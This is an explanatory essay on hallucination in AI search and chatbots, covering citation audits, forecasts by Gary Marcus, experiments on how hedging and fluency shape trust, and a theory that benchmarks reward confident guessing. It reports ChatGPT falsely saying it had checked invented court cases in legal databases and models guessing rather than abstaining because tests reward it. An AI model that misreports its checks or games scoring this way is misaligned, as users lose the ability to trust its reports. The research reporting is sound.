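The annotators gave their highest helpfulness rating to YouChat, the product with the worst citations, and their lowest to Bing Chat, which had the highest precision. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and perceived helpfulness, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The four pairs of averages in the table reproduce that number, so it compares four products, whose ratings differ by less than a third of a point. It does not show that, within one product, answers that seem more helpful tend to have worse citations. The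 high ratings are more informative, because all four products scored above 4.3 from people who, like most readers, had not yet checked the links.

Liu and colleagues attribute the inverse relationship between citation accuracy and usefulness to copying. A web page will usually support text that follows it closely, but that text may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution. The citations were accurate, but the answer was of little use. A product that departs further from its sources can write a more relevant answer that those sources support less well.

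One of the audit's examples closely resembles Bard's mistake. An answer about the Webb telescope included the claim that it had "captured the first direct image of an exoplanet", and cited a NASA page whose headline was about Webb confirming "its first exoplanet". The model had turned a first for the telescope into a first in history. Nobody has shown that Bard's error arose in this way, but the example shows that a small change to a true statement can make it false. Readers could find the error by opening the link, but people who ask what the telescope has discovered lately are unlikely to know enough to be suspicious.

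Citations gave the least support to answers on questions that a search was unlikely to answer directly. Average citation recall was 63.4% for past Google queries with a short answer on Wikipedia, and 44.3% for the All Souls essay questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that when the retrieved pages do not contain an answer, the model writes one anyway, without citations to support it.

Unsupported sentences may still be true, so none of these figures is an error rate. The annotators judged whole sentences, so one unsupported detail was enough to fail an otherwise supported sentence. Accuracy can improve while support declines. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that answers became more accurate when Google moved its AI Overviews to a newer model, but the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to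 56%.

### How Marcus's forecasts turned out

Marcus made four forecasts about search between December 2022 and February 2023. He hedged most of them with "might" or "may", which makes them harder to prove wrong.

His forecast that the errors would not be fixed soon was right. He set no deadline, and asked whether a cure would take weeks, months, years or decades. Reid Hoffman, a member of Microsoft's board, was more specific. In September 2023 he said he would bet "any sum of money" that hallucinations could fall to the level of human experts within months. More than two years later, tests by the startup Oumi found that AI Overviews were accurate only about nine times in ten, according to a New York Times analysis carried by the Miami Herald.

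In February 2023, Marcus wrote, "I do actually think that these problems will eventually get ironed out," possibly after "important fresh discoveries". Better accuracy therefore doesn't refute him, although it weakens the case that fixing the errors requires a fundamentally new approach.

Marcus was also right that combining search with a language model was promising but unready. He called the hybrids from Perplexity and You.com "an interesting idea" that might allow faster updates, but said people could not yet count on them. The audit confirmed within months that such systems were unready. The idea's promise has held up as well, since Google has placed generated answers at the top of its results since 2024. His forecast was fairly safe, but it was more accurate than the enthusiasm of the time. A week after the Bing launch, The Bulwark's *Microsoft Is Getting Ready to Eat Google's Lunch*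 (2023) described Bing Chat as an apparent "existential threat" to Google's dominance. Nearly two years later, Marcus could point out that Google's share of searches had not fallen much.

The third forecast failed. Marcus thought that if the errors persisted, people might quickly tire of chat-based search and go back to searching the old way. The errors persisted, but use grew. In October 2026, Pichai said that AI features were driving the strongest growth in Google queries in five years (Kanchwala, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*). Queries in AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, were about three times as long as traditional ones. Google obviously benefits from crediting its AI, and some of the extra queries may come from people who did not get what they needed the first time. Still, *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (Forrester, 2026) finds that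 AI Mode's use is growing faster than its revenue, which suggests that users are not going back to lists of links.

Marcus was wrong that people would leave, perhaps because users who can't tell truth from falsehood in the answers don't notice most of the errors and so have little reason to leave. He had expected that same difficulty to make them stop using the chatbots. Users may also have decided that a quick answer that is usually right is worth an occasional mistake. Both explanations fit the growth in use, but only the first involves over-trust.

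The fourth forecast was about fake websites, and there is little evidence on it. In a post republished by Communications of the ACM in early 2023, Marcus described a ring of sites that falsely claimed the actress Mayim Bialek sold cannabis gummies. Many were still online eleven months after she denied it. Search engines treat links between sites as a sign of importance, so fake sites can raise one another's rankings. Marcus expected language models to make such rings cheap to produce, and thought they might become the biggest threat Google had ever faced, possibly reducing the value of search to zero.

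That extreme outcome has not happened, given the growth in queries. The milder claim, that planted pages can corrupt results, has some support. Shopifreaks' *Google's AI Overviews are accurate 91% of the time* (2026), a summary of the New York Times analysis, mentions that self-published blog posts can manipulate AI Overviews. This shows that a single planted page can succeed, but not that language models have filled the web with rings of fake sites. Generated answers make planted pages more dangerous in one respect, because an AI Overview can restate the claims of a site that would look shabby in a list of links in the same clean prose as everything else.

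A much larger scoring exercise also favoured Marcus. In March 2026, davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* used Claude and ChatGPT to assess 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter. Among the claims that could be checked, he was right more often than wrong, and he did best when he pointed to specific technical faults. Any bias from using language models to judge a critic of language models would probably not favour him.

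### "Two generations out of date"

Marcus repeated his criticisms in January 2023 on Ezra Klein's podcast, where he said these systems "have no conception of truth" and amount to autocomplete. The next day Nathan Labenz, who works in AI, posted a long rebuttal on Twitter that drew nearly 700,000 views. He wrote that Marcus's knowledge of language models was "two generations out of date", and that Marcus's claims had been accurate in 2020, or perhaps 2021.

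Labenz mainly argued that developers no longer relied on next-word prediction alone, but also trained models on human ratings of their answers. He reasoned that people rate wrong answers lower because they aren't useful, so the model becomes more truthful over time. He added that ChatGPT was usually right when people used it in earnest. The argument is sound when raters can recognise a wrong answer, but otherwise they may reward whichever answer sounds better, as the audit's annotators did when they rated YouChat the most helpful.

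Marcus answered in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, that Labenz and the industry's investors had been wrong to project that hallucinations would soon recede. As a new example, he cited a conversation in which a user asked ChatGPT for a negative review of the film *Wicked* and it made one up. ChatGPT then invented a scandal in which the critic Mark Kermode had reviewed a film without seeing it. When the user asked for a link to that review, ChatGPT apologised and said the review did not exist.

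Later in the same post, though, Marcus concedes that hallucinations "may have declined, but they certainly haven't vanished". This partly grants Labenz's claim that they had receded. One bad conversation shows that ChatGPT could still invent things in 2024, which Labenz had not denied. Neither man offered figures to show whether it did so less often than in 2022.

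## How wording and fluency shape readers' trust, 2024–2026

Readers who can't check an answer have to judge it by other features, such as who gives it and how sure it sounds. These features help people judge what another person knows, but they are poor evidence that a language model is right. Experiments since 2024 show that readers rely on them anyway when judging a model's answers, and that some changes in wording make readers doubt wrong answers without making them doubt right ones.

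### Five ways to judge a source

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), the philosopher P. D. Magnus starts from ordinary testimony. When a student says they come from Vermont, a teacher normally believes it, assuming that the student knows and is sincere. Magnus argues that neither assumption fits a chatbot, because a chatbot has no beliefs in the usual sense. Someone reading a chatbot's answer is more like someone who finds an anonymous claim on an unfamiliar website, and people have several methods for dealing with such claims.

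One approach is to ask whether the source is an authority. In 2023 a US judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, though it could not consult any. Magnus concludes that a chatbot cannot be an authority, because it has a model of what people write but no model of the world they write about. He considers a counterexample, a small model that learned only from records of the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that a chatbot learns from those records mixed with everything else people have written about Othello, including Shakespeare's play, and that the other text can cause errors. This is close to Marcus's view, and Anthropic's experiment with Texas and California counts against it too. The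 legal example is also dated, because many chatbots can now search.

Style is also a poor guide, since a language model can write like an expert without the expert's knowledge, as Galactica did. Readers can also check whether the content is plausible, but Magnus finds that this helps them reject false answers, not confirm true ones. ChatGPT once named William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis as the philosophers behind the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis". Readers can see that two of the names are wrong without knowing what the thesis is. Inferring that a plausible answer is probably true is reasonable with a person who would mention that they were guessing, but a chatbot may give no such warning.

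Another method is to test a source on things the reader already knows. Magnus calls this "calibration", though it has nothing to do with stated confidence. It works with people because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where the reader's does. ChatGPT gave a fairly good account of inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and then a false account of the related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which appears in only a handful of papers. When Magnus asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, ChatGPT replied that it had no information, so its success with inductive risk seems to have prompted the false account. Chatbots also tend to be least reliable on obscure topics, which readers tend to know least about too, so a chatbot's reliability is fairly likely to end where the reader's knowledge does.

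The last method is to compare several sources. Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly can expose errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for a birthday three times, it gave three different dates, so at least two were wrong. Agreement between attempts is weaker evidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake. A chatbot can also help a reader who is going to consult other sources, because checking a suggested answer is often much quicker than finding one, as with a half-remembered film. Magnus thinks that repeated asking adds little and that such a reader doesn't need the chatbot, but both points seem too strong.

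Magnus argues that people should trust chatbots only if they have a reason they can explain clearly. A measured accuracy rate could be such a reason, but he objects that any rate depends on the model, the topic and the phrasing of the question, and that companies keep changing their models. This is a good reason not to rely on one overall figure, but a recent test of a particular product on similar questions is still a better guide than the style of its answers.

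### Measuring the calibration gap

Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and his colleagues gave 301 native English speakers in the United States 40 questions each from the MMLU exam (UC Irvine, 2025). Participants saw a model's answer with its usual explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They consistently overestimated this probability, and the explanations did not help them judge which answers were right.

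The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which ordinary answers do not show. The calibration gap is the difference between the two. They also measured a "discrimination gap", the difference between how well the model's confidence and the reader's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. A hypothetical set of four answers shows why both matter:

| Answer | Model's internal confidence | Reader's confidence |
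|---|---|---|
| Right | 95% | 90% |
| Right | 90% | 90% |
| Right | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong | 35% | 90% |
| **Average** | **75%** | **90%** |

The calibration gap here is 15 percentage points. A common way to measure discrimination is to pair each right answer with each wrong one and count how often the right one has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. The model scores 100% and the reader 50%, which is no better than chance. Taking 15 points off each of the reader's estimates would close the calibration gap, but the reader would still believe the wrong answer as much as the right ones.

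The calibration gap compares readers' confidence with the model's internal confidence, not with the accuracy of its answers. In the example, the model's average confidence of 75% happens to match its accuracy of three right answers out of four. If a model's internal confidence is too high, a reader whose confidence matches it will still over-trust the answers.

The study came out in January 2025, so the size of the overestimate is a historical figure for models from 2024 or earlier. More accurate models can shrink the overestimate, but readers will still be unable to pick out the remaining errors.

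### Length, fluency and tone

Steyvers and his colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. Participants had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. Trusting longer explanations makes sense with people, who tend to run out of things to say about a subject they don't know, but a language model can easily produce another paragraph about anything.

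Fluency can make up for inaccuracy in how users rate chatbots. Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information with a curt one that gave correct answers. According to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated the two equally highly. Accuracy probably still counted for something, since users who cared only about eloquence should have rated the eloquent chatbot higher. But the ratings alone would have given someone choosing between the two no reason to prefer the accurate one.

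A friendly, conversational tone has a similar effect. Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that participants found the more conversational version more credible. The researchers think a conversational reply weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition. Sundar adds that a reply to a person's exact question seems tailored to them.

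One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. A plausibility check, the one method Magnus thought could still expose bad answers, should have caught that easily. The tone evidently made the check less effective, though participants may still have doubted the claim, since people can rate a claim as more credible without believing it.

Confident wording can also raise trust. Aalborg University in Denmark tested four styles of answer on 24 people, combining confident or uncertain wording with "I" or "the system". Confident answers seemed more credible, and participants more often chose the chatbot as their main source after reading them. But some grew sceptical when the chatbot sounded very sure and couldn't back up what it said. With so few participants, these results are only suggestive.

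Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) note in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that people tend to rely on a plain "The answer is…" even more than on wording that stresses certainty. This may be because people rarely say "I'm certain" about things nobody would question, so the phrase hints at doubt. Models seldom express a level of confidence unless a prompt asks for it, so they usually use the plain wording that readers trust most.

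### "I'm not sure, but…"

If plain statements invite too much trust, adding a hedge might reduce it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But…* with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. The researchers chose questions that most people could not answer from memory and that a search engine would not answer directly. Participants could use any resources they liked.

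Three of the four groups also saw answers from "AI System A", a fictional search engine, while the fourth had no AI system. The search engine's text came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in July 2023, and four of its eight answers were wrong. The first group saw only plain answers beginning "Yes" or "No". For the second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one.

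| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Final answer matched the system's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the system's answers (out of 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
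| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

First-person hedges made participants agree with the system less and answer more accurately than the plain group, and both differences were statistically significant. The differences for impersonal hedges were smaller and not statistically significant.

Because exactly half of the system's answers were right, agreement and accuracy together give a rough idea of which answers participants stopped following. Let r be the share of right answers that they followed and w the share of wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question produces the right one, so:

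agreement = (r + w) / 2

accuracy = (r + 1 − w) / 2

Participants who saw answers without hedges followed about 95% of the right answers and about 67% of the wrong ones. Those who saw first-person hedges followed about 98% of the right answers and about 52% of the wrong ones. These estimates are approximate because Kim and colleagues adjusted their percentages statistically, but they fit the exploratory analysis in which the researchers attribute the gain in accuracy to reduced over-reliance on wrong answers.

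The hedges probably had this effect because they prompted people to check. They were placed at random, so they carried no information about which answers were wrong, but a search tends to confirm a right answer and expose a wrong one. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Hedges would probably do much less for readers who have no time to check or nowhere to look.

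The group without AI was the most accurate and the fastest, so the hedges mostly undid harm that the system had caused. A real product that was right far more than half the time would have done less harm.

Participants agreed with 70.9% of the answers that carried an impersonal hedge and 84.7% of those that didn't, a significant difference and a larger one than first-person hedges produced. Agreement with the unhedged answers was also higher than the 80.9% in the group that saw no hedges at all. That may be chance, or readers who see hedges on some answers may take the absence of one as a sign that an answer is safe to trust. If so, a system that hedges only some of its errors makes the others more believable.

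Companies may hesitate to use first-person hedges, because participants who saw them were less willing to use the system. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal in its answers". Impersonal hedges didn't reduce willingness to use the system, but they also did less to improve accuracy.

Participants also treated links as a sign of reliability. Across the three groups with AI, they said they had based 64–72% of their final answers on their own reading of the linked sources, but they clicked a link on only 31–35% of the questions. One participant explained that if a link's title gave the same answer as the system, they assumed the answer was right. Some participants may therefore have counted looking at the list of links as reading the sources.

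### The same hedge in another language

A hedge helps only if readers take it as a sign of doubt, and that depends partly on the language. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. After each question, they saw only the opening words of a model's response, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the response or look up the answer. Withholding the rest of the response made the task less realistic than the medical experiment, but it ensured that the content of the answer could not influence the choice. Because the same people were tested in both languages, differences between, say, Japanese and American participants could not explain the results.

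Participants relied more on every kind of expression of confidence or doubt in Japanese than in English, even hedges. Japanese speakers commonly use phrases like "I think" and "maybe" when they have no particular doubt, so these phrases are a weaker sign of doubt. Participants relied less on strongly confident wording in German than in English, while French differed little from English.

Models had picked up some of these habits. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, an older model from May 2024, to include an expression of confidence or doubt, it used a weak one in 59% of its Japanese answers and only about 4% of its English ones. Japanese readers are also the most likely to ignore the hedge, so the more frequent hedging does not show that they are safer.

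Rathi and colleagues combined the two effects by multiplying the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong by the share of such wording that people relied on:

English: 11.3% × 66.3% ≈ 7.5%

Japanese: 14.9% × 78.9% ≈ 11.7%

By this measure, the risk of relying on a wrong, strongly worded answer was more than 50% higher in Japanese. The figures need some care because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions. They also leave out hedged answers, which were the majority in Japanese, so they don't show that Japanese speakers would believe more false answers overall. Even so, they show that developers can't translate an English hedge and expect it to work equally well.

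### Which remedies spare the right answers

Shorter explanations would probably lower trust in all answers, correct or not, because longer ones in Steyvers's experiment raised readers' confidence without any gain in accuracy. A less chatty tone may do the same, but Liao and Sundar's participants saw only false information, so their experiment can't show how tone affects trust in correct answers. Such changes are useful while readers expect too much of a system, but they add to under-trust once it is more accurate than readers believe.

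General warnings have had mixed results. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people a mixture of true answers and hallucinations from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. A warning that the answers might be wrong had the desired effect of lowering the ratings of false answers but not of true ones. It did not change how willing people were to like or share them.

A general warning is the same for every answer, so participants must have spotted the false ones through their own knowledge or closer reading. That is hard on an unfamiliar subject, and harder when the errors are subtle, as newer models' errors tend to be. In Liao and Sundar's health experiment, a small icon warning that information might be incorrect did not reduce trust. Participants may also have overlooked the icon during the conversation, whereas Nahar and colleagues had asked people to judge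 the answers.

Liao and Sundar got better results with a button that let users check whether evidence supported the reply. The button was optional for some participants, while others had to click it to continue. McVerry reports that trust fell only among those who clicked, and that nearly half of those given the choice did click. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, a problem the compulsory version avoids. In principle, a button like this should not lower trust in correct answers, because the check would confirm them, but the study did not test this.

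Matching hedges to the model's internal confidence is the only remedy in these experiments that gives readers information about the specific answer they are reading. Steyvers and his colleagues changed the prompts so that answers began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", depending on that confidence. According to UC Irvine, participants' confidence closely followed the wording. They became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

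Even hedges that match a model's confidence lower trust in right answers the model was unsure of. How many right answers are affected depends on how well the model's confidence tracks its accuracy, and asking a model to express its confidence does not guarantee that its wording will indicate how accurate it is. When Rathi and colleagues asked two of Meta's Llama models from July 2024 to do this, the answers were about equally accurate whether the wording was weak or strong. Readers who relied on those hedges would have rejected right answers about as readily as wrong ones.

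## Why training rewards confident guesses: the 2025 theory and later tests

Chatbots seldom say "I don't know", even when they are mostly guessing. In September 2025, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech proposed a two-part explanation. Pretraining leads a model to make up facts it had no chance to learn, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Post-training could teach the model to abstain instead, but developers compare models mainly on tests that score a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know". Models have since become much more accurate, but when the top model on one hard test of factual recall doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of abstaining.

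### From sorting statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues begin with sorting statements into valid ones and errors, a simpler task than writing them. In their imagined test, half the statements are valid and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. A language model can do this sorting because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors, and as an error otherwise.

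A model that sorts badly will also write badly:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. Delta (δ) is the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the cut-off of 1/E and the share of the model's own output that does.

The proof covers the two mistakes a sorter can make. The first is accepting an error. The model gives that error a probability above 1/E, but the error makes up only 1/(2E) of the sorting test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate in writing as to the error rate in sorting. The second is rejecting valid statements, which means that the training text contains statements whose probability under the model is at most 1/E. If δ is small, these improbable statements make up about as much of the model's output as of the training text. Little of that output can be valid, because there are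 only V valid statements and each of the improbable ones has a probability of at most 1/E, so the rest must be errors.

For example, suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, and a model must name a date. One date is right and 364 are wrong. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the sorter rejects them all. It is right to reject the wrong dates but wrong to reject the real birthday, which makes up half the test, so its error rate is 50%. No date has a probability above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The formula therefore gives a minimum error rate for the model of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

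The bound is only useful if there are many more wrong answers than right ones. For a yes-or-no question, V/E is 1, so the formula guarantees nothing. The bound also requires a small δ, which is a weak form of calibration in the probabilities the model assigns to text, not in any confidence it states in words. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

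A system can avoid errors altogether if it gives up this kind of calibration. For example, it could always reply "I don't know", or answer only the questions stored in a database and decline the rest. Kalai and colleagues therefore apply their bound only to base models and reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable.

### Facts that appear once

The bound doesn't give the number of facts a model has had no chance to learn. Kalai and Vempala had already suggested a way to estimate this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, based on a method of Alan Turing's. Suppose someone collects 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are of people who come up only once. Turing's method estimates that about 20% of further mentions will be of people not yet mentioned. A base model trained on that collection should then get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may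 well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, but they are counted because their number indicates how many it never saw.

The singleton rate is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, the 2025 paper proves that with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

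For birthdays, 2/E is about half a percentage point. The next term is about 12 points for a million training examples and 1.5 points for 100 million. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the error rate must therefore be at least 18%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version published in Nature, reports that a follow-up experiment by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the link between singletons and hallucination.

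Consistent with the theory, models rarely make mistakes about facts that appear in many texts, such as Einstein's birthday and the capitals of countries. The 20% estimate assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it, so someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more errors.

The 2025 version also fixes a weakness in the earlier one. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework had no notion of truth independent of the training data, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinated" whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version takes the division between valid statements and errors as given, and it adds questions and abstentions.

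Some errors come from how models process text rather than from rare facts. Models work with tokens, not letters, so counting letters is awkward for them. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

Invented references are harder to explain. Researchers publicise their work, so a paper's title usually appears in several places and is seldom a singleton, yet models are notorious for making references up. This does not contradict the bound, which is only a minimum, but it means the singleton rate does not account for this kind of hallucination.

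### Why guessing survives post-training

Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. However unsure the model is, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies out of 10. An abstention would probably earn 3 or 4, while a reply with factual errors could earn 5 or 6. According to OpenAI's summary of the paper, evaluations contribute to hallucinations indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which models to adopt.

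SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows what a single accuracy figure can hide. Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on it:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

On accuracy, o4-mini ranks first, although more than three-quarters of its replies were wrong. When instructed to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Its abstention rate fell by about 62 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by only six. Roughly one in ten of the extra guesses was right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions that it would have got wrong.

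The researchers then tried a simple safeguard on four larger models. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores, so rounding may put them off by a point:

| | Right, without the check | Right, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
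| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, and it cut GPT-5's errors by about two-thirds. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave the check out.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should charge for errors. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If p is the probability that the answer is right:

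expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, which the 2025 paper misprints as 2. If a model's confidence is 60%, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading, its expected score from guessing would be 0.6 points.

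| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score when 60% sure | Expected score when 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | 0.5 |

American college entrance exams once used penalties like these. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question itself. No single penalty suits every use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. The same model can then guess when the stated penalty is low and abstain when it is high. Kalai and colleagues also want stated penalties added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because separate hallucination tests have attracted little attention.

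The four larger models did respond when the question stated the rule. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and the consistency check raised it further to 0.30. The check improved every model's score at every penalty, so developers would have a reason to adopt it.

But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, worse than if they had declined every question. They had been told the penalty for an error and still answered too often, so better incentives at test time aren't enough. A model also has to recognise which of its answers are doubtful.

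### Objections and Marcus's rival cause

The evidence that leaderboards cause today's guessing is indirect. Kalai and colleagues show that popular tests reward guessing and that a different scoring rule would favour a more cautious system, but not that developers who changed their tests would end up with more cautious models. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so a developer can accept a lower accuracy score in exchange for fewer errors.

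Other parts of post-training may also encourage confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites research finding that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), Dan Klein, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that developers optimise for speed, user satisfaction and helpfulness, and that optimising for anything other than truth will erode truth. If so, new benchmark rules would remove only one of several pressures.

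The proposed tests also differ from ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions a penalty but still guess when someone asks for a drug dose. The scoring also has categories only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, though a hedged guess or a less specific answer is often more useful than no answer.

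Search does not remove the incentive to guess either. It reduces the number of questions a model can't answer, but when a search finds nothing useful, ordinary grading still rewards a guess.

Another objection is that a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates these failures from facts the model never stored by varying how much of the source text a question supplies, and identifies recall as the bottleneck. The singleton rate doesn't measure recall failures, so even an accurate count of unseen facts could greatly underestimate a model's errors.

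Marcus instead blames the lack of a separate record for each person or thing. Both accounts predict that errors would remain even with perfect training data, but they differ on which facts models should get right. Rarity does not explain well why an AI Overview called Harry Shearer British, since many pages give the birthplace of a well-known actor. Invented references are a similar case. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may represent references badly, and note that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles. This is close to Marcus's diagnosis.

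Marcus's account is less helpful on the remedy. GPT-5-mini gave about a quarter as many wrong answers as o4-mini, largely by declining more questions, which did not require a new kind of memory. But when a model declines, the reader still has to find the answer elsewhere.

### How well models judge their own answers

A model can abstain sensibly only if its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Researchers often measure this by grouping answers by confidence, then averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, or 75%. It gives another 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, or 60%. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the weighted average, called the calibration error, is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

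Post-training tends to increase this error. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of six open-weight models on the MMLU exam. On average, the chat versions were more accurate (73% against 68%) but had a larger calibration error (about 22 points against 6). Post-training itself accounted for most of the increase, and the user-assistant chat format added about 3 points.

The researchers suspected that models are biased towards their own replies. To test this, they gave each model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They presented the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. They tested all four options of each question, three of which were wrong,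 so the models were also surer of answers they would not have chosen.

Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" therefore produces the most confident estimate. Pasting the answer into a new conversation as the user's own suggestion should produce a more cautious one. The largest model in the experiment had 70 billion parameters, and the effect may be smaller or larger in the leading commercial systems.

Confidence is also least reliable on hard questions. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 for answers and the probability that each was right. The models reported 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and mostly underconfident on easier science questions.

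To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also stated the probability that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability came from official US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. They tended to be underconfident on easier versions of the question.

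People show the same pattern, which can arise without vanity in either people or models. If confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Models that reason before answering were much better calibrated on the lifespan task. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average probability of being right was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other models.

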